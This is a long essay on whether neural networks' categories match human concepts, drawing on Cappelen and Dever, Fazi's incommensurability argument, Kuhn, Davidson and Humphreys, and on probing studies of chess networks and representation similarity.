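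On this account, training replaces the naming ceremony for SmartCredit. Programmers label past cases as high or low risk, and a scoring function measures how well the outputs match the labels. The outputs come to be about high risk because training scored them against high risk.

Whether a network's category counts as the same as a human one depends partly on how we define the network's category. Suppose a programmer called Pat labels thousands of borrowers and wrongly marks three of them, A, B and C, as high risk. If the network's category is whatever the borrowers marked high risk share, it is "high risk, or one of A, B and C". If it is whatever Pat meant to mark, it is "high risk". Pat might also invent some borrowers to fill out the data, and their labels would reflect only Pat's opinion, since there is no fact about whether they would have repaid.

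The choice of scoring function can also affect which category a theory attributes to the network. Suppose SmartCredit estimates a probability p that a borrower labelled "high risk" is high risk. One common penalty, the Brier score, is $2(1-p)^2$ when it counts both classes. Another, the log-loss, is $-\log_{10} p$ in the version the book uses. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2%, from 1.960 to 1.996, while the log-loss rises by half, from 2 to 3. If bitcoin speculators are the people about whom SmartCredit is most often confidently wrong, the network's category might be "high risk" under a theory that uses the Brier score, but "bitcoin speculator, or high-risk non-speculator" under one that uses the log-loss.

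Cappelen and Dever choose between such readings by adapting a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that a correct interpretation maximizes the knowledge of the one being interpreted. In their version, it maximizes the interpreters' knowledge instead, since people use these systems to learn things. The best reading of SmartCredit then depends on how many speculators apply for loans and what the bank does with the scores.

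The principle makes the theory usable, but it has drawbacks. Identical networks in two banks could have different categories, and a rule that favors the most informative reading makes it easier to conclude that a machine shares a category people care about. Cappelen and Dever accept some looseness, finding it plausible that many of these questions have no answer yet and that the answers will depend on how people come to use the systems.

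Sharing a reference also guarantees much less than Lucie wants. Cappelen and Dever say that showing how SmartCredit can call her high risk falls far short of justifying the label. "High risk" could mean the same thing in the network's output and in an assessor's report even if the two arrive at it in completely different ways.

### Alfred's objections

The book presents the opposing view through Alfred, an imagined engineer who builds AI systems and thinks he can ignore all this. He considers it loose talk to say that a program means something. When a doctor reports that SkinVision, an app that evaluates moles, "said" a mole was probably malignant, Alfred thinks the doctor said it, not the app. Asked why the printout matches the doctor's words so well, he suggests that the programmer is speaking through the machine.

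Alfred's opponent in the dialogue imagines a perverse programmer who makes SkinVision print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" over certain moles. If the programmer supplies the meaning, SkinVision has become a terrible piece of legal software. Alfred finds this absurd, because the program's training made it a medical detector. This answer damages his position, since it appeals to the program's history, as externalists do.

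In Cappelen and Dever's dialogue, Alfred's stronger argument compares his programs to hammers. He wants a pedestrian detector whose beep makes drivers swerve, and he doesn't care whether the beep means "pedestrian". His opponent replies that people use SkinVision to find something out, which nobody does with a hammer. They end up agreeing only that talk of meaning is as dispensable for machines as it is for people, and Cappelen and Dever don't claim to have refuted Alfred.

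They think he should have argued that outputs are only evidence. Smoke is evidence of fire without meaning "fire", and a reliable stop-sign detector could likewise be evidence of stop signs. They respond to this argument by asking what makes it a detector of stop signs. Training shows only that it responds to some property, S, that most of the positive examples had and most of the negative ones lacked. A few pieces of colored tape can make a network misclassify an object that people still recognize easily, so having S is not the same as being a stop sign.

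This reply is also a problem for their own view. If the training history makes the output about stop signs while the network responds to S, a bank or a carmaker needs to know about S, whatever the output means. A lender that only wants to price loans could manage with evidence alone, as long as it keeps checking that the evidence is reliable. It could then call the network's verdict on Lucie unhelpful, but not mistaken, because a verdict has to be about something to be mistaken.

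### Applying, refining, cutting across, displacing

These tests make it easier to define four relations between a model's category and a human one. A model applies a human category when it sorts by the distinction people intend, so that departures from that distinction are errors, as with a spam filter that learns from what users mark as spam. It refines a category when it keeps the old boundary, or nearly, and divides the cases inside it, for instance by separating borrowers likely to default within a year from those likely to default later. It cuts across a category when its classes mix cases from both sides of the old boundary. It displaces a category when the people responsible for a decision use the model's output instead of that category.

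It can be hard to tell how a model's category relates to the human one. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that learns from doctors' labels and keeps adjusting its categories as new patients arrive, until its results often differ from the original labels. Perhaps the doctors made mistakes and the program now applies their category better than they did. Perhaps "cancer" was a confused category that combined distinct conditions, and the program has found a sounder one that only partly overlaps with it. Or the program may have drifted to a random collection of facts about blood chemistry. Agreement with the old labels falls in all three cases, so doctors would need other evidence to distinguish them, such as how patients respond to treatment.

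Unlike the other relations, displacement concerns who or what makes the decision, and it can occur with or without a change in what the category means. Suppose SmartCredit now decides every application, and its outputs do mean "high risk" in the officers' sense. The bank still refuses people for being high risk, so the category is unchanged, but the network has replaced the officers' judgment of who is high risk.

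Conversely, a category that is unfamiliar to people can still complement their own. Suppose a model groups applicants by how they scroll through the online form and prints a group number in each file. The loan officer has no concept like it, but if she treats the number as one clue among many, she still decides the case by her own idea of risk. So whether a model's categories are familiar doesn't show whether people remain in charge of a lender's decisions.

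The content of a model's category can also change after the model has taken over, without anyone noticing. In another story from Cappelen and Dever, a programmer trains a network to predict which loans will default. Missing a large default costs the bank more than wrongly refusing a small loan, so she starts scoring the network by how much money its mistakes lose. It now makes more mistakes about which loans will default, but arguably it has become a detector of costly defaults and makes no more mistakes about those than before. Next she scores it by the bank's overall finances. Profits rise, but she no longer knows what the program detects when the chief executive asks her.

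She could answer that the model selects loans to improve the bank's finances. But if a human adviser gave that answer, the bank would think he was holding something back, because it wants to know what his rule is, not why he uses it. The screen showed "yes" throughout, but the category behind that word changed at least once, and by the end nobody could state it.

### What human labels carry into a model

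Labels are the main reason to expect a model to share a human category. The bank tells Lucie that with a different training set, the same initial network could have become a program for working out people's politics or favorite movies. People disagree about how much human thinking comes in with the labels. Several philosophers of science, including Mieke Boon, hold that machine learning must rely on the theories of the field it is applied to.

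In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini disagree about one stage, building the model, which they argue is theory-indifferent, meaning that nobody has to consult the field's theory to do it. By "theory" they mean a field's whole background knowledge, including its vocabulary. They accept that scientists need this knowledge to use a model, and that it is already present in the data, because curators of a biological database classify its contents in biologists' terms. The trained model inherits these assumptions, an effect they call theory-infection.

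Termine and colleagues contrast this with the standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people. Without a theory of infection, nobody would know which variables to use or how to connect them. But a machine-learning engineer can take a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain images and retrain it to detect arthritis in images of knees. She needs new labelled images and perhaps some technical adjustments, but no theory of knees. Older methods required experts to choose features such as the thickness of the cortex, but deep networks can extract features from the pixels. Termine and colleagues acknowledge exceptions but claim that accurate models don't require knowledge of what they model. One exception is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose designers drew on knowledge of how proteins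 fold.

The argument treats data preparation as a separate stage because different people usually prepare the data and build the models, and many models share one data set. These reasons show that the stages can be separated, but not that the first matters less. The two halves of the account fit together well on the question of sameness. The labels set a human category as the model's target, and no human theory constrains how the model reaches it. That would explain how a model's category could have the same reference as a human one and still fail the test of role.

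Labels can also leave it unclear which human category a model has learned. Suppose the assessors whose scores trained SmartCredit consistently marked down people from one neighborhood out of prejudice. The network's low scores for that neighborhood are errors if its category is creditworthiness, which the assessors meant to record, but correct if its category is whatever earned a low score from an assessor. A bank has a practical reason to adopt the first interpretation, because it treats the prejudice as a mistake, and then to check the scores against actual repayments.

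### Groups that match no human category

Some classes that models use have no human counterpart. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, give as examples people who use a certain web browser or have a certain apartment number. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, calls such classes algorithmic groups when they match no group that discrimination law protects. Some have ordinary names, such as dog owners, gamblers and "sad teens", and companies already use them to target advertising and set prices. Others are incomprehensible because they are defined by pixels, mouse movements or electronic signals. A group can also be incomprehensible when the data behind it is familiar. For example, a program might cluster people by how often they use certain words, but nobody could say what the boundary between two clusters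 means.

The named groups are another example of how a category's content and role can vary separately. People already had the category "dog owner", but loan officers didn't use it. If a model starts refusing people loans because they own dogs, the old category has a new role in lending.

A model's output can apply a human category even when the groups used to produce it are incomprehensible, so it matters which part of the model one asks about. For example, a cluster of mouse movements matches no human category under any of the tests, but a lender's model may use it to produce an output labelled "high risk". On Cappelen and Dever's account, that output can still have its ordinary meaning.

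Discrimination law offers members of these groups little help. In Europe, they generally have to show a link to a protected ground such as ethnicity or sex. The European Court of Justice has declined to recognize obesity as a ground in its own right, and in a pension case it declined to combine age and sexual orientation into a new one. Wachter thinks it unrealistic to expect the court to add video gamers, let alone groups defined by their clicks. These groups mostly lack the features that usually earn protection, such as a history of oppression or a recognized place in society.

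Wachter argues that algorithmic groups deserve protection anyway, because people can't in practice change their membership. She calls this artificial immutability and traces it to five sources. The criteria may be secret, too vague to act on, or unstable. They may depend on behavior that people don't control or notice, such as eye movements in a video interview. Or they may match no social concept, so people can't attach meaning to them. Disclosure alone doesn't solve this, since someone who learns that software tracks her eyes still doesn't know what eye movement is ideal.

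The argument fits the incomprehensible groups better than the named ones. A dog owner who learns the rule could give up the dog. Wachter treats whether a lender may expect this as a separate question of justification, which her theory doesn't try to answer. A group that lacks a social concept now may also gain one later. By Freiesleben's definition, a machine's category would become a human concept as soon as one person could use it and explain it to others.

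### People who respond to being classified

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people often change in response to being categorized, which the tests so far don't account for. Calling something a quark makes no difference to the quark, but a person who receives a diagnosis may start to see herself in terms of it and behave differently. Experts then revise their description to fit the changed patients, and the new description affects patients again. Hacking called this a looping effect. One of his main examples was multiple personality. When psychiatrists revived the diagnosis around 1970, patients typically had two or three personalities, and within a decade the average was 17.

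People can respond to credit scores in the same way. Borrowers who know that missed payments lower their score may start paying on time, which makes them better risks. Others may find ways to change their score without changing their risk. Either way, the model's next training set describes borrowers who behave differently, and last year's 90% agreement between officer and model may not hold for them.

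People can't respond in this way to a group they have never heard of, and Wachter notes that members of algorithmic groups often don't know they belong to one. But a classification can also change people by changing how others treat them. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because of how she scrolls, and she borrows elsewhere at a much higher rate and defaults. If her default enters the next set of training data, it will seem to confirm that people who scroll like her are bad risks.

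After several such rounds, "high risk" might no longer refer to what it did at the start. Cappelen and Dever discuss a similar change in names, using an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Many years later another man settles there, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first they are saying false things about the absent man. But as more of their beliefs about "Turnip" come from the newcomer, the name gradually comes to refer to him. A lender's category could shift in the same way. It might at first refer to people who are likely to default, and later to people who are likely to default because the lender refused them before.

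## The argument that human and machine abstractions share no common measure

A bank that asks whether SmartCredit's "high risk" is the same category as a loan officer's assumes that it can compare the two. Fazi calls human and machine abstractions incommensurable and doubts that any common standard exists for comparing them. She concludes that attempts to translate what a network has learned into human terms may fail because the network contains nothing that people could translate. If so, further research on SmartCredit might never give Lucie the explanation she wants.

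### Fazi's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Two parties can share an abstraction only if they have some experience in common.
2. People and computing machines have no experience in common, because a machine doesn't live a life.
3. So no common standard can measure human and machine abstractions against each other.
4. So explanation, understood as translating a machine's abstractions into human ones, may find nothing to translate.

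Fazi herself uses the word "may." She presents the last step as a risk for research on explaining AI and leaves the question open.

One of Fazi's examples is the handwritten zero. Older programming methods coped badly with handwriting because people recognize a zero easily but struggle to write down a rule for doing so. A deep network needs no such rule, only thousands of scanned examples. If someone explains that the network classified a scan as a zero because the figure is an upright oval, then on her account they are describing how a person might have recognized the zero, not what the network did.

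AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, is a more extreme case. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned from millions of moves by past players. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves in 2017 and within days played better than any human. The only available explanation for a given move would be the program's weighted connections, which would mean little to a player. DeepMind called its performance superhuman, but Fazi thinks "non-human" would be more accurate. People and AlphaGo Zero can still be compared by who wins, so her claim has to be about how they choose moves rather than how well they play.

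Fazi mainly criticizes research such as the explainable-AI program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA wanted models that people could interpret more easily, paired with interfaces that would explain the results to users. Some projects built networks out of small modules, and others borrowed from the psychology of human expertise. Fazi objects that this approach treats explanation as translation, and so assumes that a machine's abstractions have human equivalents. She worries that the black box is full of things no person could ever have represented, whereas the political theorist Langdon Winner warned sociologists of technology that they might open it and find nothing inside.

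### Incommensurable does not mean incomparable

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. Suppose some unit of length fits exactly n times into the side of a square and m times into its diagonal. By Pythagoras's theorem, $m^2 = 2n^2$, and no positive whole numbers satisfy that equation. So the side and the diagonal have no common unit. But the diagonal is visibly longer, and arithmetic shows that it is between 1.41 and 1.42 times as long.

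In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each applied the word "incommensurable" to successive scientific theories. Both claimed, as Kuhn (1983) recalled in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, that the meanings of scientific terms often change with the theory. When that happens, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

*The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the word "planet" as an example. Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. "Planets orbit the sun" is therefore correct in Copernicus's vocabulary but incoherent in Ptolemy's, where the sun is itself a planet. Kuhn later explained such cases with a rule about words for kinds of things. Two kinds can't overlap unless one contains the other, as "mammal" contains "dog".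 Ptolemy's planets and Copernicus's both include Mars, but neither group contains the other, so an astronomer can't simply add the new kind to the old list.

Feyerabend was more concerned with logic. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian may both predict that a ball will fall. The Aristotelian means that its impetus will push it toward its natural place, and the Newtonian means that gravity will pull it toward the center of the earth. Feyerabend concluded that predictions from two such theories can neither agree with nor contradict each other in any formal sense. Yet he still thought that experiments could help scientists choose between incommensurable theories. Kuhn, too, repeatedly denied that incommensurable theories could not be compared.

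Fazi accepts this point and argues that comparing people with machines is difficult but not impossible. But she wants a more radical version of incommensurability than Kuhn's or Feyerabend's. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories were incommensurable even though both men had the same kind of eyes, looked at the same sky and agreed about what most words meant. Fazi's version relies on the absence of such common experience, so the history of astronomy provides little evidence for it.

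### Translating a term and learning to use it

Kuhn came to distinguish translating a term from learning to understand it. *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes a historian reading Aristotle's physics, where the word usually translated as "motion" covers every change that has a starting point and an end point, including a plant's growth as well as a stone's fall. No single modern word has the same meaning, and substituting "motion" makes some passages look absurd. But Kuhn eventually learned to read them. He thought that a speaker of one language could, with enough effort and imagination, understand anything said in another. Doing so requires becoming bilingual, and a bilingual person may still be unable to translate everything.

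Physics students learn Newton's "force" in this way, with almost no use of definitions. Teachers point to a stretched spring or a straining muscle, and also to cases where the word doesn't apply. Kuhn remembered a lecturer sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass, which helped him give up the intuition that a moving object needs something to keep it moving. Students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together, along with the laws that connect them.

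A loan officer might learn one of SmartCredit's distinctions by the same method. Suppose a number inside the network is high for some applicants and low for others, and no word describes the difference. An engineer could show her fifty files of each kind and how the credit score changes when he alters the number. If she could then sort new files correctly and predict the effect on the score, she would have learned the distinction without translating it. Chess grandmasters have learned some ideas from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, in a broadly similar way.

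Fazi herself cites Kuhn's distinction between translation and interpretation, and criticizes explainable-AI research for confusing the two. The distinction strengthens her case against DARPA's approach but weakens her own conclusion. An explanation succeeds if the person who receives it understands, and Kuhn argued that people can come to understand what they can't translate. People might therefore be able to learn a good deal of what is in the black box even if none of it could be translated.

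Translation still matters to anyone with little time. A research team can spend months studying one distinction that a network makes, but Lucie can't be expected to study a hundred strangers' files before she disputes a refusal. She needs the explanation in words she already knows.

Learning from a network is also harder than learning from a physics teacher. The teacher uses "force" fluently and can correct a student's mistakes. Nobody is fluent in SmartCredit's distinctions, so the officer can check her guesses only against the network's numbers. Kuhn adds that students can't start learning Newtonian physics without an existing vocabulary for objects, places and times. The officer has a similar vocabulary when the inputs are incomes and debts, but she would have much less to build on if they were mouse movements.

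### Davidson's objection

The best-known attack on incommensurability is the philosopher Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973). A conceptual scheme is a system of categories that organizes experience. Davidson associated having a scheme with having a language, so two people have different schemes only if their languages can't be translated into each other. He argued that nobody could make sense of a language that couldn't be translated at all.

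Davidson's argument depends on how people interpret one another. Suppose two friends watch a ketch sail by, and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." A yawl is a similar boat with its rear mast set further back. The speaker may have misjudged where the mast was, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. His friend can weigh the two possibilities only because she assumes that he sees the same boat and shares most of her beliefs about it. Without that assumption, she couldn't interpret his words, and so couldn't find any of them mistaken. Davidson called this assumption charity and held that interpreters must make it. If people couldn't interpret any of a creature's sounds, they would have no reason to believe it was speaking.

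Davidson also noted that people who believe in incommensurable schemes still describe them in familiar language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf used English to convey what was supposedly alien about Hopi, and Kuhn described old science in modern terms. Davidson accepted that translation can fail locally, since such failures are noticeable when most translation succeeds. But he thought that even in these cases no principle could settle whether other people have different concepts or only different opinions.

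Kuhn's distinction helps him defend the claim that translation can fail locally. An English book can teach its readers what Aristotle meant by "motion" even though English had no word for it, so a description in English doesn't prove that a translation exists. But the distinction doesn't answer the argument against total failure, because the readers could not learn the word unless they understood most of the book.

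Davidson's argument poses a dilemma for Fazi, who describes the features a network learns as something close to concepts and as products of "algorithmic thought". If they are concepts, we need evidence of this, and the obvious evidence is that people can interpret some of them. If they are only numbers in a mechanism, they don't form a rival scheme, and it is no surprise that we can't translate them, just as we can't translate digestion.

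She could try to avoid this problem by rejecting Davidson's link between concepts and language. His argument concerns speakers who hold sentences to be true, and a network that reads digits doesn't hold any sentence to be true. Many people also believe that infants and some animals have concepts before or without language. A researcher might then credit a network with a concept because of how it sorts new cases. But anyone who reports that the network accepts these marks as zeros and rejects those has already begun to interpret the concept, and so understands it partly, though perhaps very little.

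### Hallucinations and separate worlds

Fazi made a different argument in a 2024 essay on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It concerned synthesis, the philosopher Immanuel Kant's term for combining many representations into a unified whole. She argued that a language model builds an internal "world" out of relations among its representations of words, rather than referring to the outside world. For example, a model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", although it has no childhood memories of Mediterranean summers. Because this essay was not about whether people can explain what models do, an objection to it may not affect the 2021 argument.

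In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, the media theorist Shane Denson (2025) uses Davidson to challenge the idea of a separate world. He considers hallucinations, plausible but false outputs such as citations of articles that don't exist. A reader who calls such a citation an error assumes it is about the same journals and libraries she uses. She can notice the error only because she understands most of the output as ordinary language about familiar things. Denson admits that everyday assumptions like hers might beg the question, but he agrees with Davidson that there is no other way to identify particular errors.

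He also explains how a model without senses could share a world with people by relying on them as its senses. The people who wrote its training text had bodies and lived among the things they wrote about. Training breaks the link between any one writer's belief and any one output, but the writers' beliefs still shape the outputs as a whole.

Fazi (2025), in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, answers that hallucinations are errors only from a human point of view. A model produces a likely continuation of a text by the same process whether the result is true or false. People and machines exchange text, she argues, but not necessarily its meaning. She rejects the charge of relativism. She notes that Kuhn came to call incommensurability local rather than total, and says she has always considered comparing people and machines difficult but necessary. In her view, machines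 have one world, humans have another, and they share a third. She compares this to contact with aliens, who would come from their own world while both sides tried to build a common space.

Fazi is right that the process is the same in both cases, but this doesn't make falsehood a matter of viewpoint. If a model cites an article that nobody wrote, the citation is false whether or not a reader notices. Fazi suggests that, for the model, outputs are true insofar as they cohere with its encodings. But then it is hard to see how the model could ever be wrong about its own world, and if its representations can't be wrong, they hardly seem to represent anything.

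Denson's argument is strong for outputs in ordinary language, but it doesn't apply to the processing behind them. He agrees that nobody translates between a model's words and the lists of numbers it computes with. A chatbot could write to Lucie that her debts are too high, and the sentence would be about her actual debts, but she still couldn't tell what 13,483 had to do with her. Denson could therefore be right about the language models of 2025 without refuting what Fazi argued about deep networks in 2021.

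Fazi's own comparison with aliens is a bigger problem for the 2021 argument. If people and aliens could build a common space after leading entirely separate lives, then communication doesn't require shared experience, which at most makes it easier.

### Whether sharing an abstraction requires common experience

Ordinary cases also count against the premise that sharing an abstraction requires common experience. A person born blind can learn that ripe tomatoes are red, that red is more like orange than green, and that a red light means stop, and she can discuss colors sensibly with people who see them. Kuhn used a comparison with maps to explain how people who learned a word from entirely different examples can still communicate fully. Two people's maps of the United States may use different coordinate systems, but they will find Chicago in the same place if both maps preserve the relative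 distances. Similarly, speakers need the same pattern of relations among their words, but they can learn it from different examples.

Fazi could reply that a blind person shares nearly everything else in human life with her friends. That is true, and it shows that "common experience" could mean two things. If it means some common ground, such as objects that both parties respond to, the premise is plausible, but it is doubtful that people and machines have none, since a person and a network can classify the same scans. If it means a shared life, machines clearly lack it, but the premise is much less plausible. The argument must use the same meaning in its first two steps, and neither meaning makes both steps convincing.

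The premise also implies that the network is one of the two parties to a conversation. But an engineer usually does the explaining, and the engineer and Lucie have plenty in common. A biologist can teach students how bats find moths by echo even though neither she nor the students have ever done it. She can describe how the bat's hearing works without conveying what it is like to be a bat.

Like SmartCredit, the small loan network described earlier has no experiences, but a loan officer can still summarize neuron B as "earns well, owes little, pays late anyway". So the absence of common experience can't be the reason that deep networks are hard to explain. Fazi might say that the officer's phrase is a human representation applied to a number, not the machine's own abstraction. She makes a similar point about DARPA's representations, which might be useful to people without playing any part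 in the machine's operation. But if the phrase correctly predicts when the neuron's value rises, the officer knows what she wanted to know about it. Incommensurability in this sense would be compatible with a good explanation.

### What training data supplies

The amount of common ground depends on the network. Large language models have the most, since they learn from enormous amounts of text that people wrote. In the handwriting case, people drew and labelled the digits. They also developed numerals that people can write by hand and tell apart by eye, so even the raw shapes reflect human perception. As with SmartCredit, though, the labels specify what the network should output without determining how it gets there.

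AlphaGo Zero, which Fazi chose for its independence from people, has the least human input, but people still gave it the board, the legal moves and the rule for deciding who has won. Fazi notes that the deep-learning part of the program computes two main functions, one that proposes promising moves and one that evaluates positions. Strong human players do both too. So even in this case, the program and its opponents have the same task and the same standard of success.

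A network can perform the same task as a person without using the same features. In *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, Buijsman and Durán (2024) point out that networks which recognize objects accurately often fail when an object appears in an unusual place or at an unusual angle. A person who sees a school bus lying on its side still knows what it is. These failures suggest that the networks rely on different features from people. However, researchers found the differences by counting the networks' mistakes on pictures that people can classify, which is a common measure of performance and provides some evidence about the features as well.

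### If the incommensurability is only local

McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's incommensurability was a local thesis from the start, not a retreat from a bolder one. For a neural network, a local thesis would mean that many of its features match or nearly match human concepts, while certain groups of features don't. Researchers could tell which are which only by investigating each network.

A missing word is also not enough to make a feature incommensurable with human concepts. A short text from HfG Karlsruhe, a German university of arts and design, gives the example of "umami", which may be translatable only by analogy. English speakers have nonetheless borrowed the word, and cooks use it without difficulty. The text warns against adopting relativism just because two vocabularies don't match item by item.

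Fazi's premises don't support a local thesis, on which only some features resist translation. Every machine lacks a human life, so if that lack blocked translation, it would do so for every feature of every network. It therefore can't explain why neuron B has a simple description while a number deep inside SmartCredit has none. The explanation must be something that differs between them, such as how many inputs a feature combines or what data the network learned from. Researchers can investigate such differences by experimenting on trained networks, and have found both matches and mismatches with human concepts.

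The argument is still useful as a warning to anyone who explains a network in human words. People who have to give an explanation tend to choose the nearest familiar concept, even if it fits poorly. "It looks for ovals" might correctly describe how the digit network handles a thousand tidy zeros. But the description would fail if the network rejected a clean oval drawn in an unusual thickness, or accepted a zero so broken that no oval remained. People can test for this, and a failure would show that this human concept doesn't fit, but not that no concept could.

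### Science that exceeds human abilities

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defends a weaker claim that avoids most of these difficulties. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), he argues that computers have pushed people away from the center of science, because humans are no longer the best authority in a growning number of fields. This leaves people in what he calls the anthropocentric predicament, in which they have to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

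Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all this. A simulation can be opaque even if every quantity in it is familiar. For example, a weather model may calculate only with temperature, pressure and wind, but no one could check its billions of steps. The obstacle is the speed and complexity of the computation, and Humphreys doesn't need to assume anything about shared experience. Some opacity could also disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that now require a simulation, because people could follow the derivation.

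He does recognize that a complete record of a process may still leave people without the concepts they need. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a "mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could recognize temperature or turbulence. Physicists already had those concepts from elsewhere, but some simulations produce large-scale patterns for which scientists have to introduce new descriptions. Fazi fears that a network's abstractions may be impossible for people to represent, whereas in Weinberg's example people understood a process by using concepts that appear nowhere in its smallest steps.

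Humphreys also distinguishes hybrid science, where people work with machines and the representations have to suit both, from fully automated science, where they would need to suit only the machines. He expected science to remain hybrid for the near future. A bank that has to answer to its customers is in a hybrid situation too, and can choose a model partly for how well people can follow it. Humphreys counts how far people could understand truly alien categories among the challenges that computational science raises. He leaves that question open, while Fazi tries to settle it with an argument about experience.

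The predicament he describes includes evaluating a method as well as understanding it, and people can partly evaluate a method without understanding every step. Buijsman and Durán describe computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a computer's output if the system is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known results, a record of successful use and the judgment of experts. On this view, a bank could be justified in relying on SmartCredit without being able to interpret its features.

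But the bank would also have to know when SmartCredit stops being reliable. Buijsman and Durán discuss a network that scientists trained to stand in for part of a climate model. It was highly accurate in tests but failed once the sea surface warmed by more than 4 kelvin, because its training data included no such temperatures. SmartCredit could fail in the same way in a recession worse than any in its data. If the bank can't interpret the features behind the scores, it will have trouble predicting which borrowers the network will score wrongly.

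## Evidence that trained models do or do not form human concepts

If human and machine concepts differ only in places, researchers have to examine each network to find out where. They have examined chess programs, image classifiers and language models, and the results seem to conflict. Some networks contain distinctions that people also make, without having been taught those distinctions. Others classify correctly using patterns that no person can see.

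### Chess concepts without human games

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go, so it can't have picked up human concepts from human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for such concepts in its network. They treated a concept as a rule that assigns a number to every chess position. One rule gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose designers had written formulas for king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and similar ideas.

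For each concept, they fitted a linear probe, a formula that multiplies every number in one layer of the network by a weight and adds up the results. If the total predicts the concept's value in new positions, the layer contains information about the concept in an easily readable form. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions, for all 20 layers and many stages of training. They also fitted probes to the raw board and to the network before training, because a good score might otherwise only mean that the concept was easy to read off the board.

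For many concepts, both comparisons gave low scores. The trained network's scores stayed low for about the first 32,000 of its million training steps, then rose quickly. They also rose through about the tenth layer, then usually leveled off or fell. In a separate test, McGrath and colleagues used the difference in the number of each kind of piece to predict the network's estimate of who would win. The resulting weights were close to the values that chess players conventionally give the pieces.

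This is strong evidence that a network can learn human distinctions without human examples. But the positions came from a database of human games, so the probes provide little evidence about positions that people never reach. A probe also shows only that a concept can be read from the network, not that the network uses it.

AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also developed differently from that of human players. Early recorded games nearly all began with the same move, and players gradually adopted others. AlphaZero started by treating all first moves alike and then narrowed them down. Its preferences also varied between training runs. In one famous opening, two of four runs gave about 90% of their preference to one reply, and the other two gave over 85% to a different reply. Today's experts consider the two replies equally good.

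Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, came to a more pessimistic conclusion about another program, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible continuations. They probed four of its 18 layers for six concepts, such as control of the center. In early layers, their best method recognized concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. They describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien" representations.

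Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, making memorized openings useless. With the best method, accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. They infer that the program memorized patterns and didn't understand principles. However, probes fitted only to Chess960 positions also did poorly. There were only 40 such positions per concept, so the probes may have had too little data.

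The results of the two chess studies conflict less than their conclusions. McGrath and colleagues also found that many concepts became no easier, or even harder, to read in later layers, and they couldn't explain most of the patterns they found there. The last layers have to produce a move, and a network that has already used king safety to compare moves doesn't need to keep a readable record of it. A falling score shows only that the concept has become harder to read, not that the network has replaced it with an alien one. The high early scores are also hard to interpret. Lomasov and colleagues report no comparison with the raw board or an untrained network, so some of that 85% may have been readable before the network processed the board.

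### How to compare two representations

A probe can find only concepts that researchers already have in mind. Researchers can also test, without a list of concepts, whether two systems represent the same things as similar. They can't directly compare the numbers inside two networks, since one may describe an object with two numbers and the other with three, so they compute how similar every pair of objects is within each network and then compare those similarities.

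Suppose model A represents a tomato as (0.8, 0.6), milk as (1, 0) and a table as (0, 1). Model B represents the tomato as (1, 0, 0), milk as (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the table as (0, 0.6, 0.8). A common way to measure similarity is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results. For tomato and milk in model A, that gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8.

| Pair | Similarity in model A | Similarity in model B |
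|---|---|---|
| Tomato and milk | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tomato and table | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Milk and table | 0.00 | 0.48 |

How well the models agree depends on the measure. The table is the odd one out in both, because tomato and milk are the most similar pair in each. The models agree on the nearest neighbor for two of the three objects, the tomato and the milk, but the table is nearest to the tomato in A and to the milk in B. The correlation between the two columns of numbers is only 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match.

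The nearest-object comparison has a general form called mutual nearest-neighbor overlap. For each of n items, researchers list the k most similar items in each model and count how many appear on both lists:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the list of item i's k nearest neighbors in model A. Unrelated models would score k/(n−1) on average. With three items and one neighbor, that average is one half, so the score of two thirds is not much better than chance.

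### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used this measure to argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 image models and found that the ones able to do more tasks were more similar to one another. They also compared image models with language models by giving the image models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models had more neighbors in common with the image models.

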